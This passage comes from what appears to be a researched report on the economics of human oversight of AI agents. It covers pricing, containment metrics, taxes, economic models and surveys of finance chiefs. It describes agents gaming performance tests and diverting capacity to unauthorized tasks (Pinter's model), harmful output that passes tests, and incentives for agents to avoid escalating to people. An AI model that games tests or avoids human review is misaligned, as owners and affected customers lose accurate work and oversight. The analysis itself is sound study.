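Vendors' contracts can also affect how much people are involved. Some vendors of customer-service agents charge only for cases that the agent completes. Intercom's agent Fin costs $0.99 per successful outcome on top of a monthly plan, with no charge for a conversation it hands over because someone asked for a human. Zendesk gives customers an allowance of automated resolutions and does not deduct cases that a person finishes. Sierra usually doesn't charge for escalated cases, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*.

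Charging only for claims the agent completes gives buyers some incentive to use people. Suppose the agent in the example costs $2 for every claim it completes and nothing for claims it hands over, so completing all 200,000 still costs $400,000. If a person takes over a claim, the department saves $2 in fees and spends about $8 on staff time. With a flat annual fee, it would spend the same $8 and save nothing. The department still wants few handovers because the staff time costs more than the fee it saves.

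The vendor, by contrast, loses $2 every time its agent hands over a claim, so it has a financial reason to build an agent that keeps going when it should ask for help. In departments where people see only the cases the agent passes to them, the vendor loses that $2 whenever a person reviews a claim. It loses nothing when someone checks completed claims afterward, unless the check leads to a refund. Fin, for example, still charges if an employee joins a conversation after the customer has received an answer and has not asked for more help.

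A buyer can set up a procedure in which the agent collects the details of a case and then passes it to a person for approval. Fin's vendor charges $0.99 for this handoff, the same as for a case the agent resolves alone, so it has no reason to discourage the procedure. However, Fin's resolution rate includes only conversations resolved without human involvement, so a company that requires a person to approve every refund would pay the usual fee and report a lower rate.

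Scores like this one could matter more than the fees. Contact centers often use a containment rate, the percentage of customer interactions that an AI system completes without passing them to a person. NiCE Cognigy's *Containment Rate* describes it as the main measure of how well automation works, and raising it as the central goal for teams that run AI contact centers. Decagon's *What is chatbot containment rate* gives an example in which 730 of 1,000 customers who start a chat finish without asking for a human, a rate of 73%. It puts the best deployments at 70–80% and average ones at 40–55%.

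A manager with a containment target has a reason to make people harder to reach. An AI agent lowers the containment rate when it refers a doubtful case to an expert and raises it when it guesses, at least until the customer comes back. The metric therefore penalizes even useful handovers. It has less effect on reviewers whom customers never see. Under the stricter definition that Decagon describes, a session counts as contained if the customer confirms that the problem is solved, or if no human contact follows within a set period, typically 24 hours. Someone who checks a sample of conversations the next week without contacting customers would not change the rate.

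These metrics also count silence as success. If a customer leaves after receiving an answer and does not return within 24 hours, Fin counts the issue as resolved and charges for it. That can include a frustrated customer who gives up, although Fin cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model judge from the conversation whether the agent met the request. Conversations that fail this test do not use up the business's allowance. This standard is stricter, but a model that reads only the conversation would probably miss the error in a clear, polite answer based on the wrong policy document. An answer counts as a success if neither the customer nor the model detects its error, and finding such errors is a large part of a reviewer's job.

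Sierra argues that paying for outcomes aligns the vendor's interests with the buyer's. This is partly right, because a vendor that loses its fee when customers complain has a reason to avoid errors that customers notice. Sierra also points out that under the older model, in which companies pay for each employee who uses the software, an agent that reduces staff also reduces the vendor's revenue. That gives the vendor a reason to sell tools that assist employees and keep them in their jobs, so pricing can favor either keeping staff or cutting them.

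The published terms show the vendors' incentives but not how vendors or buyers respond to them. The terms also come from customer service, where many questions are minor. In Forrester's study, AI agents resolve inquiries about things like order tracking, opening hours and returns. A wrong answer about opening hours costs far less than $2,860, so few companies would pay someone to check it, whatever the contract's terms. The incentives are more worrying if companies use the same pricing and targets for insurance claims or medical bills.

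### Taxes on labor and software

Taxes make people more expensive relative to software. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effective US tax rate on labor at between 25.5% and 33.5%. It put the rate on software and equipment at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of that decline came from more generous depreciation rules, which let businesses deduct the cost of purchases sooner.

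These rules have changed since the paper came out. The 2017 reforms let businesses deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year, which is called full expensing, but that deduction began to phase out in 2023. Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) reports that the 2025 tax act restored full expensing for equipment and other short-lived assets. According to Greenberg Traurig's *2025 tax act key changes for businesses and individuals*, the change is permanent and covers "certain computer software". The accounting firm RSM says companies that develop software in the United States can now deduct those costs immediately instead of over five years.

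*How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) puts today's tax rates at 25.5% for labor and 5% for software and equipment. These match the 2020 paper's lower estimate for labor and its estimate for software after 2017. The 2025 act restored the most important depreciation rule of that period, so 5% is probably still about right. The labor figure includes personal income tax, payroll taxes and benefits such as employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, so only part of it appears as a tax in a company's accounts.

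Expensing alone explains little of the gap for a company choosing an AI agent. If the company buys software for $400,000 and pays corporate tax at 21%, deducting the full price immediately saves $84,000 in tax. If it spreads the deductions over three years, the savings are worth about $77,000 at a 9% discount rate. The $7,000 difference is less than 2% of the price. A company that rents its agent generally deducts the subscription as an ordinary cost anyway, as it does wages.

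The larger difference is that wages are also subject to payroll and income taxes. Batchelder (2026) argues in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense* that permanent expensing, combined with the rest of the federal tax system, favors capital over labor because it effectively exempts normal profits on business investment from tax. Businesses that borrow to invest can benefit even more, because some projects that lose money before tax become profitable after tax.

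If the company in the example bore the entire 25.5% tax on labor, removing the tax would lower the cost of the five reviewers from $400,000 to $298,000 and the break-even loss per error from about $2,860 to $2,130. This is a rough upper limit, and the real effect is likely smaller because employees usually bear part of the tax through lower take-home pay. A fall in the catch rate from 70% to 20% has a far larger effect, raising the break-even loss to $10,000.

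The tax system adds to the cost of a reviewer in the same way as it adds to the cost of someone who retypes invoices. A company pays more of this tax with the reviewed agent than with the unchecked one only because it needs ten employees instead of five. It pays the most with the assistant, because all 20 employees stay on the payroll.

Taxes matter most where people and software cost about the same. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, companies give each task to whichever can do it more cheaply, so a tax advantage for software leads them to choose it when the costs are close. They estimate that moving to the best possible tax rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. If those rates couldn't be adopted, they calculate that an extra tax of 10.15% on automation would help, because companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost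 by more than 10.15%. The unchecked agent replaces $1.2 million of wages with $400,000 of software, a cut of two-thirds, so a tax of this size would not stop it. Taxes are more likely to affect a choice between five reviewers and automated checking software at a similar price.

Critics dispute whether the extra automation is harmful. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* uses the example of self-checkout machines to object that the argument leaves out the useful work cashiers can do once they leave the checkout. This is a reasonable point about employment, but for oversight it depends on which jobs people move to. A claims handler who moves to sales may be just as productive as before but no longer checks any claims.

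Most proposed tax changes would affect reviewers only indirectly. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* emphasizes cutting back first-year depreciation, which would make purchased software slightly more expensive whether or not anyone checks it. *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) describes Wyden's proposal for an excise tax on data centers, which could raise the price of both assistants and agents. A payroll tax cut would directly lower the cost of employing reviewers, along with every other employee.

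## Economic models of deploying AI without checking it

A company can count every cost correctly and still profit from an AI agent that nobody checks. Economists have modeled when this happens, how it affects everyone else, and whether changes in wages and prices counteract it. Their conclusions differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much an AI system's mistakes cost and who pays for them.

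### Strong rewards for the measured task

The basic idea predates modern AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who can measure only some of what their workers do. Paying for a measured task makes workers put more effort into it and less into everything else. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests. Factory piece rates can cause the same problem, because workers who are paid per item may let quality slip or take poor care of the machines.

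In an invented example, an accounts clerk pays invoices and looks for fraudulent ones. Four hours a day on each task is worth $400 to the employer. Eight hours on payments alone is worth only $280, because each extra hour on the same task adds less. The employer can count payments but not the frauds the clerk misses. If the clerk earns a fee per payment, all eight hours go into payments. On a fixed salary, the clerk might work only seven hours but has no reason to favor either task. Seven hours split evenly are worth about $370, so the employer does better with the salary, even though it gives the clerk less incentive to work.

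Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's time. Judging a manager by payroll savings breaks this rule if the manager is also responsible for catching an AI system's errors. In their model, however, the employer knows that the unmeasured task matters and sets pay accordingly. The model therefore explains how ROI pressure could do damage, but it also predicts that a board that understood what reviewers do would soften that pressure by not rewarding managers for payroll savings alone.

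They also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. For AI, this favors hiring separate reviewers on fixed salaries over asking whoever earns a bonus for an agent's output to check it too. The drawback, which their model doesn't include, is that a separate reviewer's position is easy to find in a budget and cut.

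### What agents can do and what people can check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the distinction between measured and unmeasured work to the whole economy. It compares two costs for every task. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task.

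The cost to verify is what a company pays for a person to establish that the work is right:

*cost to verify = wage × time until errors show ÷ the checker's experience*

Catalini and colleagues count the wait to learn how a decision turned out as a cost of checking it, even if the review itself takes an hour, because whoever signs off stays responsible until the outcome is clear. A programmer learns almost at once that a program won't compile, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often tell early how things will turn out. More computing power makes automation cheaper, but checking does not get cheaper with it, because computing power does not directly change the review time, the wait for the outcome or the reviewer's experience.

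A company automates a task if an agent costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs no more than its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking that task. These two tests divide work into four zones, shown here with invented numbers for an economy of 100 equal tasks.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 35 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 25 tasks |
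| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 15 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 25 tasks |

Agents can cheaply do 60 of these tasks, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference of ten tasks the measurability gap. This understates the problem, because agents do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The gap subtracts from those 25 the 15 tasks in the Human Artisan Zone, which people could check but agents don't do. Catalini and colleagues recognize this and treat the gap as a rough gauge.

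The paper defines the verifiable share as the portion of all tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to check, which is 35 of 100, or 35%. In its estimate of harm, the same term means the checked portion of the work that agents actually do, which is 35 of 60 tasks, or 58%. If computing became cheap enough to automate 90 tasks while people could still check only 50, at least 40 of the automated tasks would go unchecked.

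Unchecked work does no harm if the agents did what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues therefore add a measure of alignment, the degree to which agents follow human intent, which runs from 0 to 1:

*harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of agent work*

With alignment at 0.9, a verifiable share of 58% and 1,000 units of agent work, about 42 units are harmful but look like useful work at first. For example, a program might pass all its tests but contain a security flaw that nobody notices until an attacker uses it. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the company that causes it.

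Complicated work can still be easy to check. For example, people can confirm that a mathematical proof is right without knowing how the AI system found it. The worrying tasks are those where a bad result looks like a good one for a long time.

### When skipping the check pays

A task in the Runaway Risk Zone costs more to check than the company is willing to spend. If errors cause little loss, the company is right not to check. But its budget for checking may also be low because the losses fall on other people.

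Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to draft a contract and an AI agent does it for $5. The agent's draft has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that costs $10,000, an expected loss of $100. A $50 review would catch 80% of these flaws, preventing $80 of expected loss. The company bears half of any loss, and its customers bear the rest.

| Per contract | Unchecked agent | Checked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and review | $5 | $55 |
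| Expected loss to everyone | $100 | $20 |
| **Total cost to everyone** | **$105** | **$75** |
| **Total cost to the company** | **$55** | **$65** |

The review saves $30 overall, but the company saves $10 by skipping it. In general, a company gains from skipping a review if:

*share of the loss the company bears × expected loss the review prevents < cost of the review*

In this example, the company would pay for the review only if it bore more than 62.5% of the losses.

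This is what Catalini and colleagues mean when they call unverified deployment privately rational. They add that one company's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. Because the company pays for all the checking but gets only part of the benefit, it checks too little.

The company already has a perfect estimate of the losses a review would prevent, and it drops the review on the basis of that estimate. More careful ROI calculations would not change the decision, which is why Catalini and colleagues turn to remedies such as liability.

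Other economists assume that companies can't skip the check. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a company compares the full wage for a task with what it would spend on computing, human review and correction to get an acceptable result from AI. If reviewing and correcting a contract takes a quarter as long as drafting it, the AI method costs $5 for computing plus $50 for the lawyer's time, and the company adopts it. If it takes as long as drafting the contract from scratch, the company doesn't use AI. In this model, expensive checking slows down automation but never leads to unchecked output.

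That seems realistic for work whose failures the buyer sees quickly, such as an app that crashes when opened. It is less realistic for a contract whose flaw appears in a lawsuit five years later.

Cutting costs can also be a reason to keep people. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), each further improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, and the cost rises steeply at high levels of accuracy. It is often cheapest to stop at a moderate level and leave the remaining work to employees. But doing the work that the AI system can't do well enough is different from checking the work it has done, so a company could keep many of these employees and still have no one looking for errors in the automated part.

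Keeping a reviewer doesn't guarantee careful review either. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models an employee who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how deeply to check the result. The employee has two reasons to check less closely, because deeper checks take more effort and finding an error means redoing the task. The model also predicts abrupt changes in behavior. For instance, a slightly heavier workload could move an employee from checking properly to hardly checking at all, even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

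### Losing the people who could check

A company that wants human review needs people who are good at it. Catalini and colleagues argue that "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, in which people supervise AI systems, are unstable because automation gradually depletes the supply of skilled reviewers.

They call one part of this the Missing Junior Loop. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and routine work is what agents take over first. In the simplified model, experience builds up through work and practice and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run:

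*experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades*

Suppose junior staff do five units of routine work a year and their experience fades by 10% a year. Their experience settles at 50 units. If agents take over three units of the work each year, it eventually falls to 20. At unchanged wages, every task then costs two and a half times as much to verify, and some tasks become too expensive to check. Three units of simulated practice a year would restore the original level, but the company would have to pay for training that it used to get as a by-product of ordinary work.

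Experts also help automate their own jobs when they correct an AI system, because their corrections can become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold their knowledge, but each one gains from selling it before a competitor does. The corrections make agents more capable, though not necessarily easier to check.

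Companies could respond by having one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems with similar designs and training are likely to miss the same errors. The company would then record more of its work as checked while the work got less reliable. How serious this is depends on how often the two systems miss the same errors. In their model, they assume that the effect is large.

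Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mostly assists them. This fits the first step of the argument. The later steps, in which experts become scarce and checking gets worse, would take years to show up in any data.

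Expertise could decline even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn by working next to an expert and eventually match that expert's skill. When machines take over routine work, the best experts need fewer novices for each project. Some novices then work for weaker experts, learn less, and later pass on less. Output rises at first but can grow more slowly afterward.

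In Ide's model, novices can't pay for a place with a top expert, even though it would raise their later earnings, because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't have yet. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, and automation makes that offer less valuable. But if AI saves the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects, they may train more novices in total. Ide considers the early evidence on generative AI more consistent with the pessimistic outcome, but notes that it does not yet cover where the affected juniors go next.

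Ide's model is about expertise in general and does not include the work of checking AI. It still suggests that counting junior job postings is not enough, because training could get worse while the number of postings stays the same.

The main weakness in Catalini and colleagues' argument is that they take wages and verification budgets as given. If good checkers became scarce, their pay would presumably rise and more people would train for the job, though perhaps years too late. An extension of their model also assumes that experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency. Taken literally, this means a less experienced checker costs less per task, so a loss of experience would lower the cost of checking. The prediction that checking becomes less affordable therefore depends on an assumption about experts' pay that nobody has tested for this kind of work.

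### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, does let wages adjust. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies AI agents that use some of their owner's computing capacity for a task the owner never authorized. For example, an agent might use it to game a performance test without writing the software the test was meant to measure. Pinter calls this diversion, a term that excludes honest mistakes.

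The agent in this model maximizes the sum of two things:

*expected profit that the owner keeps + proxy score from the unauthorized task*

The proxy score stands for an apparent achievement, such as passing the test. The owner knows the agent has this objective but can't directly control how it uses the capacity. Each extra unit of diverted capacity raises the score by less than the one before, so the agent diverts capacity until another unit would lower profit by as much as it would raise the score.

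Pinter finds that market prices limit diversion. If agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI to combine with human labor, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Since profit is part of each agent's objective, each agent diverts less than it would have at the old wage.

A second effect works against this. Diversion raises the chance of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the output across the economy. The loss would reduce profits but not the proxy score, because the agent has already passed its test. A higher chance of loss therefore makes useful work less attractive to the agent relative to the unauthorized task.

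The balance between the two effects can produce more than one stable outcome. In one illustration, agents divert either about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. Pinter chose extreme figures for this illustration, including a common loss that destroys 99% of output. An agent whose objective gives the proxy score a small enough weight may divert nothing, even though that objective differs from its owner's.

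The restraint works only if the agent's behavior responds to the company's profit. Pinter suggests it might respond if the company's revenue pays for the agent's computing. But many agents may have narrower objectives. If an agent's training rewarded it only for closing customer complaints, a fall in wages would not lead it to close them properly.

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to score well without doing the work. More verification makes the proxy score count for less in the agent's objective, but each increase costs more than the last. Pinter finds that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, even though they ignore the common risk that their agents create for others.

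The reason is again wages. Each owner estimates the return on verification at the current wage. If all owners verify more, their agents do more useful work, the companies compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Verification then earns less than each owner expected, and the higher wages partly undo the reduction in diversion. Without common risk, people would be slightly better off if all companies verified less. But if there is common risk, extra verification also protects everyone else, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

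The result is clearer if companies move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification and keep the total about the same. They have less capacity but lose less of it to diversion, so useful output hardly changes. Less diversion also lowers the risk of a shared loss, which leaves people better off overall. Companies have to make this change together, because each one treats the shared risk as something it can't affect. For a company's AI budget, this would mean buying slightly fewer agents and spending the savings on checking them.

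To gauge the size of these effects, Pinter used three sets of estimates from each of four AI models for a hypothetical population of 10,000 software companies over one year. The models' central estimates imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. All twelve sets lead to a single outcome with low diversion, with no sign of a second, much worse one.

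These figures are weak evidence that diversion is low. Most of the final figure comes directly from the AI models' answers about how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Pinter's calculations add at most 0.13 percentage points. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply chances of common loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the economic model from data on what agents actually do.

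### Autonomous and non-autonomous AI

Companies may also prefer autonomous agents simply because agents produce more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares autonomous AI, which can do jobs by itself and advise people, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. This is close to the difference between an agent and an assistive tool.

In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises. The most knowledgeable people also earn more with autonomous AI, because agents do routine work for them, leaving them free for the hard cases. The least knowledgeable earn more with AI that only advises, because it helps them solve problems without competing for their jobs. Autonomous AI with limited abilities can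 leave them worse off than no AI at all.

A company may therefore choose an agent over an assistant because the agent really does raise output, not just because wages are easy to count. According to Ide and Talamàs, regulators who limit AI autonomy would reduce inequality but also output.

This result comes from a model in which AI makes no harmful errors. A worker or agent who can't solve a problem produces nothing, and everyone can see this. The agent never gives a wrong answer that looks right, so nobody has to check its answers. Under these conditions, autonomy can hardly reduce output, because autonomous AI can do everything non-autonomous AI can, and more.

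Under their illustrative assumptions, an agent can solve 85% of problems, and helping with one problem takes an expert half as long as doing a whole job. An expert who helps only with the problems that agents pass on can then support about 13 agents. If the expert also had to check every answer, and each check took as long as helping with a problem, the expert could support only two.

Leaving the answers unchecked could also do harm. Suppose the agent gave a wrong answer to the 15% of problems it can't solve. It would do more harm than good overall if each wrong answer did more than 5.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good. The harm is probably well below that threshold in customer service, but it could easily be above it in medicine or structural engineering.

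### Where the models disagree

The clearest disagreement is over whether companies skip checks that are worth making. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to skip them, but in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* companies never do, because only acceptable results count as output. The answer depends on how much of the loss from a bad result falls on the company that deployed the AI system.

Records of AI errors could be used to work out what share of the losses companies bear, if they included the total loss from each error and how much the company lost in refunds, fines and business. The company's own accounts aren't enough because they leave out what customers lost. The share probably varies a lot by industry. A company that uses an agent to manage its own inventory bears nearly all the loss from a mistake, while one that uses an agent to reject job applicants bears very little.

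Pinter disagrees with Catalini and colleagues about whether companies buy too little verification, although both models include harm to outsiders. They differ because wages rise in Pinter's model when all companies verify more, while Catalini and colleagues hold wages fixed. Pinter's wage effect requires a change across the whole economy, so it is little help in deciding whether one company should keep its reviewers. Pinter also treats all workers as the same, so neither model shows what happens when experienced checkers in particular become scarce. Data on checkers' pay and on how much companies spend on checking per unit of agent work would help. If agent work doubled while spending on checking stayed flat and losses from errors grew, that would support Catalini and colleagues. If checkers' pay rose and companies trained more of them, the shortage might correct itself.

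The models also assume different kinds of failure. Ide and Talamàs assume failures are obvious and harmless, Pinter assumes they come from agents pursuing something other than the owner's goal, and Catalini and colleagues assume they are errors that stay hidden. Companies could fairly cheaply recheck a random sample of finished work and record how much of it was wrong and how long the errors had gone unnoticed. If people noticed most errors within a day, leaving out the cost of checking would matter much less.

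All three models assume that companies weigh their own costs and benefits sensibly. None accounts for finance departments that ignore unquantified benefits, or for payback rules that reject projects with slow returns. Companies that make these mistakes would check AI even less than the models predict.

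## What finance chiefs say and what companies have done

If ROI pressure leads companies to replace people with agents, we would expect finance chiefs to judge AI mainly by the staff it replaces and to be willing to approve agents that act with little supervision. We would also expect companies that cut staff to report better returns. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly contradict these predictions, but many of the surveys come from companies that sell AI software or advice, and they omit some of the questions that matter most for oversight.

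### How finance chiefs judge AI

Few finance chiefs seem to judge AI mainly by headcount. For *What Happens When CFOs Get Serious About Gen AI* (2026), the business-news and research company PYMNTS surveyed 60 CFOs of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue in December 2025. They most often judged generative AI by improvements in customer experience and profit margins, and less often by headcount reduction. However, a smaller payroll also improves margins, and a growing share of the CFOs tracked cost reduction.

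The consulting firm Bain surveyed 102 CFOs in 2026 about AI in their own departments. When asked for their biggest win, 48% named speed and shorter cycle times, and 34% named headcount or cost savings.

A preference for speed could still reduce human review. Bain advises companies to ask which handoffs and approvals they really need. If a company tracks how many days it takes to close its books, a reviewer who holds up an entry for a day raises that number, so a manager might drop the review even if cutting payroll isn't the goal. Bain also argues that faster work lets a company spot exceptions and correct course sooner, so speed doesn't always mean less checking.

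Better evidence comes from researchers who don't sell AI products. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of CFOs run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The researchers collected 603 responses in November and December 2025, and another 145 from other finance executives by mid-January. The executives rated possible reasons for investing in AI on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated production efficiency and labor productivity among the highest, and cutting labor and other costs lower.

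Labor productivity is output per worker, so a company can raise it by producing more or by employing fewer people. Most companies don't seem to have cut staff to do this so far. On average, the executives said AI had a negligible effect on headcount in 2025 and expected an effect close to zero in 2026. Large companies, however, expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.8% in 2026.

The full paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), also suggests that finance chiefs recognize benefits that haven't reached the accounts. Executives credited AI with raising productivity by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to it implied much smaller gains, about 0.8% in high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The researchers think the revenue will probably come later. Executives who counted only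 cash would presumably have reported the smaller gains. Still, crediting AI with a benefit in a survey doesn't commit an executive to anything, and the same executive might demand a cash saving before approving the next project.

Other answers support the narrower claim that savings are easier to count than other benefits. For *Finance Trends*, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 1,434 finance leaders in 26 countries in spring 2026, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 36% said time and productivity metrics were key to evaluating AI, while 23% said the same of revenue. Tim Deacon, CFO of the insurer Sun Life, told Deloitte that AI's cost efficiencies are much clearer than the revenue it might bring.

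But finance departments ask for more than a return. In a study funded by the payments company Airwallex, Forrester surveyed 1,279 finance decision-makers in 11 markets in February and March 2026. When deciding whether to expand an AI project, 55% prioritized measurable ROI, 54% proven accuracy, and 52% clear governance and explainability. A department that wants proof of accuracy has to pay someone to measure it, at least before the project expands.

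The most worrying results come from *Agents of Change*, a survey commissioned by Avalara, which sells tax software, including AI agents. In June 2026, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed more than 1,500 senior finance leaders in the United States, Britain, India and Australia. All of their organizations had deployed, piloted or evaluated agents in the past year. Some 92% of the leaders felt personal career pressure to show that the agents were delivering, and half called the pressure significant. For 71%, the pressure was entirely or mostly about deploying quickly. Only 7% said their business put governance first.

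This is good evidence that finance leaders who use agents feel pressure to get quick results, but not that they have to cut staff to get them. They could instead speed up invoicing or reduce late payments. Avalara also benefits if customers conclude that they need agents with better controls, since it advertises its own agents as having them.

### How much autonomy finance departments allow

In Deloitte's survey, 77% of finance leaders were comfortable with agents going beyond recommendations to some form of autonomous decision-making, but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. The 77% could include someone who would let an agent match small invoices to purchase orders but not send a payment. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* (2026) adds that 55% required some human oversight before they would be comfortable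 deploying agents in finance.

An earlier Deloitte poll of finance and accounting professionals had a similar result. *Trust Emerges as Main Barrier to Agentic AI Adoption in Finance* (Insurance-Canada.ca, August 2025) reported that 59.7% of respondents trusted agents to make decisions only within a defined framework, with people still making the judgment calls. Another 19.9% didn't trust agents with any decisions, and 2.7% trusted them with all decisions, including judgment calls.

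Reported use is cautious as well. Forrester's respondents said AI ran an average of 11% of core finance workflows with minimal human input, and they expected that to reach 16% within a year. A senior finance director at a British travel-technology company described agents that read emails from business partners, find the relevant documents and draft replies. Employees review the output and do a final check. The director was not cutting headcount and wanted the team to spend the saved time overseeing contracts.

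Avalara asked about seven kinds of work and counted agents as autonomous if people reviewed only exceptions. The share of respondents with autonomous agents ranged from 10% in tax and in procurement to 19% in financial planning and analysis. It was 11% in accounts payable, where a mistake can send money to the wrong place. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* reports that for every kind of work, the most common arrangement was for AI to recommend and a person to approve. So the same leaders who reported pressure to move fast mostly had a person approve each decision.

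PYMNTS found even more caution in July 2025, but its sample was small. For *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025), it interviewed 60 CFOs of US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Only about seven of the companies were already using or testing agents. Of those companies' CFOs, 43% (three people) would let an agent use internal directories and carry out tasks with human approval, and none would grant substantial or full autonomy. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reports that 8.3% of the CFOs it surveyed would allow even moderate autonomy, which would be five people in a sample of 60. Agents have improved a lot since then, and these CFOs might answer differently now.

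The person who must approve an agent's work may not be able to judge it. In Avalara's survey, 76% said their finance department had no dedicated expert who understood how its agents worked. Three in ten had not updated their internal controls in the past year to cover actions that agents take or recommend. Only 31% required a vendor to document human review, or the thresholds for passing a case to a person, before its agent could operate, and 28% required logs showing how the agent reached its decisions. Pressure for speed may therefore be weakening review even where a person still has to approve the agent's work.

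Deloitte reports that in an experiment at the Canadian financial company EQB, AI agents replicated a quarterly report with 91% accuracy in about ten minutes, a process that had taken several people three days. If the other 9% was wrong, someone would have to find and fix the errors before anyone could rely on the report. If that took a day, EQB would save two days instead of almost three. A business case based only on the ten minutes would make the day of review look like a delay.

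### What finance chiefs approve for other departments

These surveys cover agents inside finance departments, where auditors and regulators look at the results and the finance chief has to answer for mistakes. Finance chiefs might be more relaxed about an agent that answers customers' questions for another department. They increasingly make decisions about spending outside finance too. In Deloitte's survey, 54% of the leaders said they lead the allocation of money for AI and technology across their company. But none of the surveys covered how much autonomy they would approve outside finance.

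Other executives seem to expect more autonomy. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of CEOs and other business executives. About a third expected autonomous AI to help people make decisions but not to make them on its own. Another 27% expected it to make decisions with minimal or no human involvement. That is nearly twice Deloitte's 14%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Deloitte asked finance leaders what they were comfortable with in critical decisions, while Gartner asked executives what they expected.

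Customer service also appears to be well ahead of finance in using AI agents. The AI assistant at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, handled two-thirds of customer inquiries in 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive. Finance departments' caution is probably a poor guide, then, to how companies use agents elsewhere.

Deloitte asked how companies approve large investments in AI and technology. The most common method, used by 27%, was to fund a pilot first and add money if it met its goals. Another 25% used a formal process that required a business case and a quantified ROI. In 23% of companies, and 28% of those in North America, an executive or the board ordered most such investments, with no process for measuring their success.

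Counting errors during a pilot could help reviewers, because the business case for expansion would then include real figures on what they catch. At EQB, each proposal to an executive investment committee has to address strategic fit, economic value, risk appetite and operational feasibility, and name nonfinancial measures for judging it later. A proposal for an unchecked agent would have to satisfy the committee on risk as well as value.

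When an executive or the board simply orders the investment, the motive may be fear of falling behind. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, cites an IBM survey of 2,000 CEOs, 64% of whom said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return.

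These answers describe approval procedures, but there appears to be no published data on which AI proposals companies accepted or rejected. A useful dataset would list both, with each system's level of autonomy, forecast savings and provisions for human review. Researchers could then check whether companies approve agents more often than assistants with the same expected value. Until someone collects such data, the claim that approval processes favor agents will depend on laboratory experiments, general surveys of corporate investment and what finance chiefs say about themselves.

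### Staff cuts and reported returns

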